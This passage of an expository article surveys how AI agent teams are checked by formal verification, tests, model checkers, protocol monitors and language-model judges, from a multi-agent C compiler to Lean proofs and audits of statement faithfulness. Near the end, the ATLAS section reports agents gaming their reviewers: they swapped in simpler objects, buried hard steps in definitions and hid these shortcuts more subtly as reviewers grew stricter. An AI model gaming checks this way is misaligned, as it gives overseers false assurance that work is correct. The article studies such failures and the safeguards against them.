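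Ordinary explanations of the mathematics mattered much less. In another test on all 341 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 with the textbook's proof and 200 without it. The models had probably already learned most of the mathematics. Unlike a diagnosis, a textbook proof also can't show what went wrong in a particular attempt.

Two other experiments come closer to testing explanations of failure. When Moalla and colleagues added the summaries between h1's sessions, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, solved 598 PutnamBench problems instead of 554. But the summaries also shorten the text the model has to reread, which may account for part of the gain.

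In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared revising a proof with starting over, using the same number of model calls for each. The proofs were in ordinary language, and another language model reviewed them before an agent translated them into Lean. Revising in response to the reviewer's objections led to a complete Lean proof within five rounds, while writing a new proof each time had not succeeded after ten. The comparison covered only one competition problem, and the objections came from a language model rather than from Lean. Revising also kept the earlier draft, which could have helped even without the objections.

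Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the kind of verdict. Such an experiment would keep the model, team and budget the same and vary whether a failed prover reports the word "rejected", Lean's error messages, or a full diagnosis. Maestro's code is public, so researchers could start by hiding the diagnoses from its coordinator.

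## Programs and agent protocols as the thing being checked

Few software projects have a formal statement of what the software should do, so teams of programming agents usually judge each other's work with tests. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described one such team in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working copy of Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

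### A compiler built against tests

The team had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose again. The tasks came from the tests. While many different tests were failing, each agent could pick its own, look for the cause and rerun the tests to check its fix. A failing test was a little like an open card on Prove2Me, since any agent could take it on without asking the others.

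Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the environment around the agents, because an agent with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter checks on each change. The agents could also run a quick version of the test suite, a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample so it could tell when it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that the team still covered everything.

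This stopped working when the agents turned to Linux, because building Linux is in effect one large test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini's solution was a new script that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, a long-established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux then ran, the bug was not in the selected files. If it didn't, the script could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC and trying again. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

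Even then, some pairs of files failed together although each file worked when GCC compiled everything else. The team needed another kind of search to find these pairs, because passing tests do not combine the way accepted proofs do.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is right to include "almost" in its title. The agents had no internet access, but they had Carlini's tests and a working C compiler, GCC, as a reference. Few new programs have such a reference. The agents' compiler still calls GCC for a small part of Linux's startup code on x86 processors, because its own version of that code takes up over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. For the demonstration video, Carlini also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program that can run.

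Chris Lattner, known for Swift and the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates implementation. Carlini's experience fits this, since most of the human work went into deciding what the tests should require. Carlini also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

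### Some inputs or every input

An ordinary test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Anthropic found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas by having an agent infer such rules for popular Python packages. But both kinds of test cover only the inputs they run, so code can pass every test and still violate its specification, as the push–relabel program did in the Maestro experiments.

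Take a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit whole number. These numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart, and on most computers a simple function returns it unchanged. All other inputs work. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting the one that fails. A proof has to cover every input that the specification allows:

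```
tests:   abs(−5) = 5,   abs(0) = 0,   abs(12) = 12
proof:   for every 32-bit number x,   abs(x) ≥ 0
```

The claim on the second line is false for the lowest number, so a sound checker will reject every attempt to prove it. The programmer then has to change the function or exclude that number in the specification. Excluding it makes the proof possible but does not stop another part of the program from supplying that number.

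In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. But a specification, like a mathematical statement, can be too weak. For example, a function that always returns 0 satisfies the specification `abs(x) ≥ 0` without computing the absolute value.

### What 239 no-crash proofs cover

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project that turned existing tests into proofs. Anthropic and a company named Theorem took 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for fuzz testing. A fuzz test feeds generated data to a library and watches for crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input up to a certain size could cause one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says that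 the work took a few weeks and that the kernel of Rocq checked the proofs. Each one establishes roughly this:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
the compiled test program exits normally
(no crash, no memory-safety error, no failed assertion)
```

A memory-safety error happens when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and attackers often exploit such errors. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could get through them all. Each part of the claim still has a boundary:

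| Inside the proof | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Library code that the test program runs | The rest of the library |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A program with a single thread | Several threads running at once |
| A program with all its libraries built in | Libraries that load when the program starts |
| A model of RISC-V processors and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Other processors, faulty hardware and errors in the model |
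| A normal exit | A correct result |

The proofs concern compiled code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. But they apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, and most users of these libraries run versions for other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

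OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, while attempting proofs, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. If a proof needed such a patch, it covers only the patched version and gives no assurance to people who still run the old one.

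OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion. If the proof checker is sound, people need to read only the specification and the model of the processor and operating system.

The limit in the last row of the table is probably the most important. For example, an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would pass a no-crash check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term logic bug for behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Somebody has to write down those rules before anyone can prove that a program follows them.

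The project did this in two cases. Claude proved that the Linux version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof doesn't show that the description itself is accurate, so the project tested that by comparing results with CPython's on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. They agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

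### Signal's compiled code

A team of agents can work toward a much stronger specification, as in Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which verified parts of the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One agent wrote the specification in Lean with human guidance. A team of prover agents then worked on their own, and the project accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The division of labor resembles that of the Poincaré project, where people reviewed the milestones and agents proved them.

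The properties go well beyond the absence of crashes. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. That is still a lot to trust, since an error in any of those lines could make a guarantee weaker than it looks.

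The researchers also tried the system on old versions of Signal with known flaws. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass. This is a good test of a specification, because one that was too weak might have let the old flaws through, but it works only for flaws that are already known. The proof covers only a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

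Both projects verified the compiled program itself. An easier method is to have an AI write a separate model of the code and prove things about the model. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used this method on a software kit for building agents, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous events). In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the proof covers only the model. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but their reasoning holds regardless.

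There is no formal description of what a language model will do next, so researchers can verify only the procedure that AI agents are supposed to follow.

### A reviewer who leaves too early

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) verifies protocols, the rules for which agent may send which message and who may use a shared resource when. Claude Opus 4.6 reads an English description of a job and writes a protocol for it in PlusCal, a notation for algorithms. A standard tool translates the protocol into TLA+, a language for describing how the state of a system can change. TLC, a model checker, then checks the translation.

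A model checker such as TLC can check a protocol without a proof. It starts from the initial state and follows every possible order of events, within set limits, to find every state the system can reach. If a state breaks a rule, TLC prints the sequence of events that led there, much like the counterexamples in Maestro's reports. The agent that wrote the protocol can use this sequence to fix the error, and TLC then checks the new version.

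One protocol had three developers and a reviewer. In simplified form, Xia and colleagues describe a reviewer that worked like this:

```
repeat until there have been 3 approvals:
    wait for a review request
    answer "approved" or "revise"
leave
```

That seems reasonable with three developers, but the following can happen:

1. The reviewer approves the work of developers A, B and C, and leaves.
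2. A's code then fails in the automated build.
3. A fixes the code and asks for another review.
4. Nobody is there to receive the request, so A waits forever.

In the repaired version, each developer sends a message when it needs no more reviews, and the reviewer leaves only after all three have done so. The old version works every time if no build fails, so a few trial runs could easily miss the problem. In another protocol, a developer held the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the program that ran the builds held the server while waiting for the repository. After the repair, each used only one of the two.

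TLC checked that the agents never all get stuck (a deadlock), that two agents never hold the same resource, that no agent finishes while still holding one, and that no messages remain unread at the end. Xia and colleagues tried the method on 48 tasks, from shared programming to drug discovery. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. Only four of the 16 hard tasks passed at the first attempt. Claude had no trouble with tasks that involved only shared resources, because it used the standard remedy of having every agent acquire them in the same order. The failures came from messages, especially when agents could retry a step. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In six of those, the deadlock had the same cause as the reviewer's, a central agent that left before the others had finished retrying.

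### Agents that depart from the protocol

The verified protocol then has to reach the agents. TraceFix copies each agent's part into its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or request for a resource that the protocol does not declare. Xia and colleagues compared this with three other arrangements, using GPT-5-mini, a small model, in simulated versions of all 48 tasks:

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
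|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, without those checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all messages and resources | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room and no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but finished fewer than half the runs, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Agents in the chat room took about four times as many steps as agents under the mediator, and three in five of their tool calls were for a resource that another agent was using.

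The agents in the second row also had prompts based on the protocol, so the difference between the first two rows measures the effect of the monitor and does not show what verification contributed. With a weaker model, performance fell by about 15 percentage points in the two arrangements that enforced the protocol and by 30 to 36 in the other two, but that difference does not show this either.

A separate experiment compared protocols that had passed TLC with ones that had not, under the same monitor. On 15 tasks, verification cut the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised the average share of objectives met from 72.6% to 82.1%. The effect was largest when the researchers made tools fail on purpose, which is when agents retry. This is good evidence that the repairs matter, but the 15 tasks presumably came from the 18 whose first protocol had failed, since a protocol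 that passes needs no repair. Averaged over all 48 tasks, the reduction in stuck runs would be closer to six percentage points than 17.

Agents with a verified protocol still got stuck in 14.1% of these runs, although TLC had found no way for the protocol to deadlock. This happened because the monitor checks only whether a message is allowed at all, not whether it comes at the right time. An agent can therefore skip a step or do two steps in the wrong order, which puts the system in a state that TLC never checked. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in the protocol, but they have not tried this.

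The model can also differ from the task. By default, TLC allowed at most three waiting messages on each channel, so its result does not cover longer queues. On some hard tasks TLC ran out of time, and the repair agent simplified the model, for instance by reducing the retries. The agents in the simulation kept retrying as before, so the model did not cover part of their behavior. Verification also had the least clear benefit on these tasks. TLC also does not check whether the work ever ends or is any good, so a reviewer who rejects everything forever breaks none of the four rules. Xia and colleagues deliberately did not require the work to end, because endless revision can be legitimate in a real process.

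### Checking a plan in Lean4Agent

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the written plan, or workflow, that a single agent follows. Each step has an instruction, the information it reads and the information it produces. A language model adds a precondition and a postcondition to each step, like the contracts on functions in *VERDICT*. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. This catches errors such as a step that refers to a field no earlier step fills in. People can miss such errors, particularly errors about which parts of an earlier conversation a step can see.

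An assumption named LLMExec links Lean's check of the workflow to the agent's behavior. Under this assumption, if a step's precondition holds, the model can carry out the step so that the postcondition holds, but it may still fail to do so. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, independently, completes all ten only about 60% of the time, and Lean's result for the workflow doesn't depend on that rate.

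Wang and colleagues therefore also check the record of each run to find the step where the assumption failed. Lean evaluates conditions with exact definitions, and Python programs check some others, such as whether a web address works. A language model judges the conditions that exist only in ordinary language, so those verdicts again depend on a reviewer that can be wrong.

The researchers had a language model write several workflows for each kind of task, and compared those that passed Lean's check with those that failed. Across five models, the passing workflows did better by an average of 14.8% on 50 hard programming problems and 9.1% on 100 questions about AI research papers. The passing workflows were separate attempts, not repaired versions of the failing ones, so they may have been better in other ways. A carefully written workflow is likely both to pass the check and to work well.

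A second method, LeanEvolve, uses the diagnosis of a failed run to rewrite the workflow and tries the same problem again. It added another 7.5% on the programming problems. Part of this gain may come simply from retrying with the error messages from the program's tests.

### A binding promise to cooperate

TraceFix and Lean4Agent assume that the agents want the same result. Jan Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* considers self-interested agents that cannot inspect one another's reasoning. The setting is the Stag Hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag if both cooperate, but each can also defect and catch a hare alone. Both do best by cooperating, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

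Suppose that in a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each agent and mutual defection 2, and that if only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent then does better by cooperating only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Two agents may therefore both defect even though both prefer mutual cooperation.

Ondras adds a wrapper, a program through which every agent must declare its choice in a binding way. One rule that produces the result is to carry out cooperation only if both agents have declared it, and otherwise to have both defect. An agent's payoffs then change as follows:

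| Agent's choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, without the wrapper | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, without the wrapper | 3 | 2 |
| Declare cooperation, with the wrapper | 4 | 2 |
| Declare defection, with the wrapper | 2 | 2 |

With the wrapper, declaring cooperation is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than declaring defection and is sometimes better. Ondras proves this in Lean for every two-player game with the Stag Hunt's order of payoffs, and for versions with any number of players. The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

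The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both agents declare defection, neither can do better by changing only its own declaration. Ondras proves that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium where no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Sensible agents would probably choose it, but Lean did not check that prediction.

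A real system would also have to meet the theorem's assumptions. The payoffs must be in the order the theorem requires, which can be hard to confirm when the agents' goals are unclear. Every agent must act only through the wrapper, because an agent that can act outside it has made no binding commitment. The wrapper also relies on a trusted source of information, called an oracle, which must be truthful. Ondras states this last condition in the Lean code, with one example of an oracle that satisfies it and one that does not. Ondras only sketches a design for secure hardware that could vouch for agents in practice.

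Other projects also state such assumptions openly. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what Lean's kernel has checked from the further assumptions an engineer needs to apply the result to a deployed system. *PerMIT* (2026), on protecting agents' long-term memory, comes with a list of ten modeling differences and a table that matches the paper's claims to the Lean code. The Lean proofs cover its main guarantee for a single user, but not for many users who share information. Writing the model in Lean also exposed mistakes in the specification, which the researchers corrected.

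## Audits of whether accepted statements mean what was intended

The formal statement of a theorem, like a specification, can differ from what its writer meant. A formal statement is faithful if it agrees with the informal claim it is meant to express. Lean cannot check faithfulness, so people and language models have to, and in 2026 several groups measured how well they do it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

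In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It is essentially this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The problem is `ℕ`, Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0. If n is 3 and a, b and c are all 0, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. The definition still compiles, because it only states a claim and does not prove it. Lean also accepts a proof of the opposite, which consists of the counterexample:

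```lean
theorem not_fermat : ¬ Fermat :=
  fun h => h 3 (le_refl 3) 0 0 0 (by norm_num)
```

The repair is to require positive numbers, as Anthropic's final theorem does according to Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ,
  0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The condition on c is redundant, since c cannot be 0 in a solution where a and b are positive. It does no harm, but a reader has to work out that it is redundant.

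*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same mistake with matrices. According to a textbook, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib gives every square matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but does not contain the identity.

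Both statements are false, so neither has a proof. A team could waste a lot of time on them, but it would not end up with an accepted theorem that means the wrong thing. The same mistake is much more dangerous in a hypothesis, because anything follows from a false assumption:

```lean
theorem anything (h : Fermat) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h not_fermat
```

Lean accepts this without a warning. With a less obvious conclusion, it could pass for a real result that depends on Fermat's Last Theorem.

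### Wrong statements that have proofs

A small change to the correct version gives a statement that is wrong and easy to prove:

```lean
∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
  ∃ n ≥ 3, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement means that for any three positive numbers a, b and c, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ fails for at least one exponent n above 2, whereas Fermat said that it fails for all of them. The proof takes two lines. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than a and b, so c⁴ = c·a³ + c·b³ is larger than a⁴ + b⁴, and the equation fails for n = 4. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless reader could mistake the result for Fermat's Last Theorem.

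Experts who reviewed one of Meta's formalized textbooks found a mistake similar to the one in Buzzard's statement, which was false because of the zero case. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v for which Av = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue, but the textbook's definition left out "nonzero". The zero vector satisfies the equation for every λ, so a theorem stating only that such a vector exists is trivially true for any number.

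A mistake that makes a statement too strong tends to make it false, so Lean keeps many of these statements out of a finished library. Statements that are mistakenly too weak are usually still provable, so Lean accepts them. Agents that write their own statements may also come to favor weak ones, because those are the ones they manage to prove.

### How much there is to read

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only natural numbers, addition and powers, so a person can check it in a minute even though the August proof has 13 million lines. Asher had one AI agent compare selected intermediate results with the published papers and a second agent challenge the first one's report. Some results in the proof covered only the special curves it needs, and others used different definitions from the papers. Asher found no mathematical error among these differences, and they don't weaken the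 final theorem, because its statement doesn't mention those curves or definitions. But anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result needs to read its statement.

Other statements take far more reading. The Hodge conjecture concerns which features of certain geometric spaces come from shapes defined by polynomial equations. A statement of it proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated conjectures relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Mathlib still lacks some of the necessary definitions, such as the cycle class map, which connects those shapes to the features.

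The classification of finite simple groups is another case. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification, each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

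The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines. By Buzzard's count, a reader needs only about 5,600 of them, which contain the definitions the statement depends on, but that is still a lot of advanced group theory. Those lines come from a library called Tau Ceti. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, AI agents write and review the library while people control the plans. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's sporadic groups carefully.

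In a discussion of the classification of finite simple groups (CFSG) in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) already contained a handwritten statement in an older version of Lean. It left out the proofs and defined most of the sporadic groups by generators and relations. If someone ported it and proved that its groups match Tau Ceti's, the two statements would support each other, since independent authors are less likely to make the same mistake.

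A project can at least make its formal statements easier to review. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of 20 fully formalized research papers in economics and computation. Each paper's definitions and theorem statements go in one short file without proofs, so a reviewer doesn't have to search through what may be more than 100,000 lines. Garg writes that formalization errors are most common in translation, and that the review still depends on finding people who can read Lean.

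### What the proof says about the list of groups

Buzzard remarks that "by far the strongest evidence" for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This sounds circular, because a proof cannot normally show that its own statement is the right one. But it does rule out some mistakes:

| Mistake in the statement | Effect on the theorem | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a sporadic group describes a different group | False, because the real one is missing from the list | Yes |
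| The list has an extra group | Still true, but weaker | No |
| One entry is a broad condition that many groups meet | Still true, and perhaps much easier to prove | No |
| "Finite simple group" leaves out some real ones | Still true, but weaker | No |
| "Finite simple group" lets in groups that belong nowhere on the list | False | Yes |

The remark is more convincing than the table suggests, because mathematicians already know that the 26 sporadic groups exist, that they all differ, and that none belongs to an infinite family. Suppose a reader confirms that the families are correct, that "finite simple group" has its usual meaning, and that each of the 26 other entries describes exactly one group. If the theorem is true, those 26 entries must cover all 26 sporadic groups, so none can be wrong or left over. Two names could be swapped without affecting the theorem. The reader would not need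 to check the details of any sporadic group.

The weak point is the assumption that each entry describes one group. In the 2024 discussion, Mario Carneiro recalled that people had suggested defining a sporadic group as the simple group with a certain enormous number of elements. Nothing in such a definition guarantees that only one group meets the condition. The most extreme condition would be "any simple group not in the families", which would make the classification trivial. Agents would probably have found that shortcut instead of writing 43 million lines, so the length of the proof is some evidence against such a condition. It is weaker evidence against an entry that is only slightly too broad.

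Nobody has proved the Hodge conjecture, so the 10,000 lines of definitions in its formal version have not been tested even by a proof. If an agent does prove the formal version, people will need to rule out that the statement was too weak before treating the conjecture as proved.

### Tests for new definitions

A project can also test a definition before relying on it, by proving facts that ought to be true of it. The choice of facts is important. An earlier example defined every number above 1 as prime. With that definition an agent can easily prove that 7 is prime, but it cannot prove that 4 is not:

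```lean
example : IsPrime 7      -- provable, so it catches nothing
example : ¬ IsPrime 4    -- not provable, which exposes the mistake
```

The wrong Bender–Knuth maps in the combinatorics textbook also satisfied many true lemmas, so a test is useful if a plausible wrong definition would fail it.

A group's number of elements is not always enough to identify it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Two of the families contain different groups of equal size, so Höhn tells them apart by counting classes of involutions, which are symmetries that undo themselves when applied twice. These proofs complement Axiom's proofs about whether the list is complete by addressing whether the listed groups are the right ones. They would support Tau Ceti's definitions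 only if someone proved that the two sets of groups match, and they do not cover the Monster, the largest sporadic group.

Some systems have automated such tests. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Theo, which tries out proposed definitions on auxiliary lemmas, and a benchmark called ShadowBench, which does something similar for whole statements. ShadowBench splits a reference claim into simpler consequences that together are equivalent to it. A candidate statement must imply each consequence, and the consequences together must imply the candidate. This catches statements that are too weak or too strong, but only if the reference is correct.

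### Comparison with a trusted statement

When people have approved a formal statement, a program can check that the agents proved that statement and not a similar one. Asher reports that the checks in Anthropic's repository confirm its code proves Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader who trusts Mathlib's statement therefore doesn't need to read Anthropic's statement.

Comparator is a general tool for checking that agents have proved the statement a person approved. The person puts the approved theorem in a file named Challenge, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the agents' work goes in a file named Solution. The settings list the theorems to compare and the axioms that the proof may use (Reservoir gives an example). If the check succeeds, the solution uses only the permitted axioms, passes Lean's kernel and proves the same statement as the challenge, so an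 agent can't pass by giving a weaker theorem the right name. The guarantee also depends on the software that isolates the agents' code during the check, because without isolation the code could interfere with the result.

On Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, people review each problem before it enters the benchmark, and Comparator checks the solutions. The organizers ask for problems that mostly use Mathlib's existing definitions, with perhaps a page of additional ones, so reviewers have little to read.

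Comparator does not check whether the challenge is stated correctly. If the file contained Buzzard's false version, no proof could pass. If it contained the version with "at least one exponent", Comparator would approve the two-line proof. Comparator works best when a theorem is famous and easy to state. For a new research paper, somebody has to write the trusted statement first.

### Two language models as judges

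Agents can write statements much faster than people can read them, so many projects use language models as judges. Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable these judges are by having several systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

Their own agent, which used GPT-5.2 with several tools, compiled 87% of the statements, but only 58% passed. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on 143 problems in theoretical computer science, where nearly all of their system's translations compiled but only 57% to 62% were faithful.

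With access to Lean, the agent wrote more correct statements but also more wrong ones that compiled. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. An agent that keeps revising a statement until it compiles can easily remove part of its meaning.

To check the judges, three people reviewed translations by another system, Aristotle. The judges agreed with the majority of reviewers in 54 of 59 cases, or 91.5%:

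| Decision | Translations | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 46 | 44 |
| Rejected by the judges | 7 | 4 |
| Did not compile | 6 | 6 |

The judges' approvals look reliable and their rejections much less so, but even a lenient judge would have had a high share of correct approvals because most of Aristotle's translations were good. Only six translations compiled but were unfaithful. The judges passed two of them, and the reviewers disagreed about one of those two.

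The results for Zhang and colleagues' own agent allow a better estimate of the judges' error rates. The judges passed 131 of its translations. An expert reviewed a sample of 70 and rejected three, which suggests that about six of the 131 were wrong. Reviewers also confirmed 54 of the judges' 67 rejections and overturned 13. So the judges passed roughly a tenth of the wrong translations and rejected roughly a tenth of the faithful ones.

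The effect of these two error rates depends on how often the author is wrong. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judges miss, and f the share of faithful ones that they reject. Then

```
share of rejections that are justified  =  e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

The share of approvals that are wrong follows from the same reasoning as for the fallible reviewers earlier. With m and f both at 10%, the results are:

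| Unfaithful translations | Justified rejections | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

As the models writing the translations improve, approvals again become more trustworthy, but rejections become mostly false alarms. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2, now judging alone, rejected 54 of their translations. Two models other than GPT-5.2 reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to translation errors, 32 to errors by the judge, and 11 to faulty textbook statements. They could not tell whether the judge or the textbook was at fault in the other seven. In one case GPT-5.2 gave essentially the same translation a 10 and a 2. The review is limited because Opus 5.5 helped judge its own translations and nobody checked the ones that GPT-5.2 approved.

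One of the four real errors would be hard to see by reading the statement. Opus 5.5 tried to state a formula for the number of different commutative groups of a given size. Lean filled in an unstated multiplication rule from its library and used it for every group, so they all looked the same and the count was always one, even for size four, where the right answer is two.

Lean can sometimes show that two translations of the same sentence are equivalent, by proving each from the other. Each proof must actually use the other statement, because any two true theorems trivially imply each other. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of approved translations and confirmed that 113 were equivalent. They found no proof for the other 70, so those remain undecided. If both translations contain the same mistake, they will still match.

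### The ATLAS textbooks

The largest test of model judges so far used ATLAS, the library that Meta's AutoformBot system produced from 26 textbooks. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe how they graded it. The books contain 4,007 definitions and theorems to formalize. By the project's own standard, 2,855 of them (71%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for a book on Lie groups to 99% for one on real analysis.

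Three judges grade each result from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness, one for whether the proof is genuine and one for code quality. The result needs at least a 3 from each judge. To discourage generous grading, the faithfulness judge is instructed to give no more than a 2 if it describes a difference as "meaningful" or "significant" in its explanation.

Ordinary software also helps the judges by searching the code for ten suspicious patterns. For example, it flags a theorem whose proof merely returns one of its assumptions, and a class of objects with no examples anywhere in the project. A warning about one definition also applies to everything that depends on it. Some of these patterns have legitimate uses, so the judge has to decide whether there is a problem.

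This was necessary because the agents often took shortcuts. They replaced manifolds and other complicated objects with much simpler ones, or put the hard part of a theorem into the definition of an object so that it needed no proof. When reviewers became stricter, the agents hid these shortcuts more subtly. They were in effect searching for mistakes that the reviewer would miss, which may be harder to spot than accidental ones. If a reviewer misses one wrong statement in ten and its errors are independent, an agent that submits five different wrong versions has a 41% chance of getting at least one through.

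In a test on one book, the full system completed 77% of its targets within a fixed budget. Without the part that ran the judges after each merge and assigned repairs, it completed 51%. This suggests that the judges' feedback is useful, but the same kind of judges also graded the outcome, so some of the improvement could come from agents learning what the judges accept.

Mathematicians who know Lean reviewed the formalization of that book, a short text on algebraic combinatorics by Richard Stanley. They approved most of it without reservations. One Lean statement improved on the book's by adding a condition without which the theorem is false. They found some smaller deviations, including a lemma that assumes a formula it should prove. They rejected the last two results because both depend on unproved axioms, and one of the results also defines an eigenvector without requiring it to be nonzero.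 They concluded that most of the work was solid but that "the hardest statements are not formalized faithfully."

Rammal and colleagues say this agrees with their judges' verdicts, which had passed 37 of the book's 39 targets. That is reassuring, but it covers one of the easier books and gives no error rate for the other 25. There is also reason for caution because, in Meek and colleagues' audit of Meta's earlier combinatorics textbook, a model found mismatches in 18% of statements.

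### Whether the fallible reviewer is back

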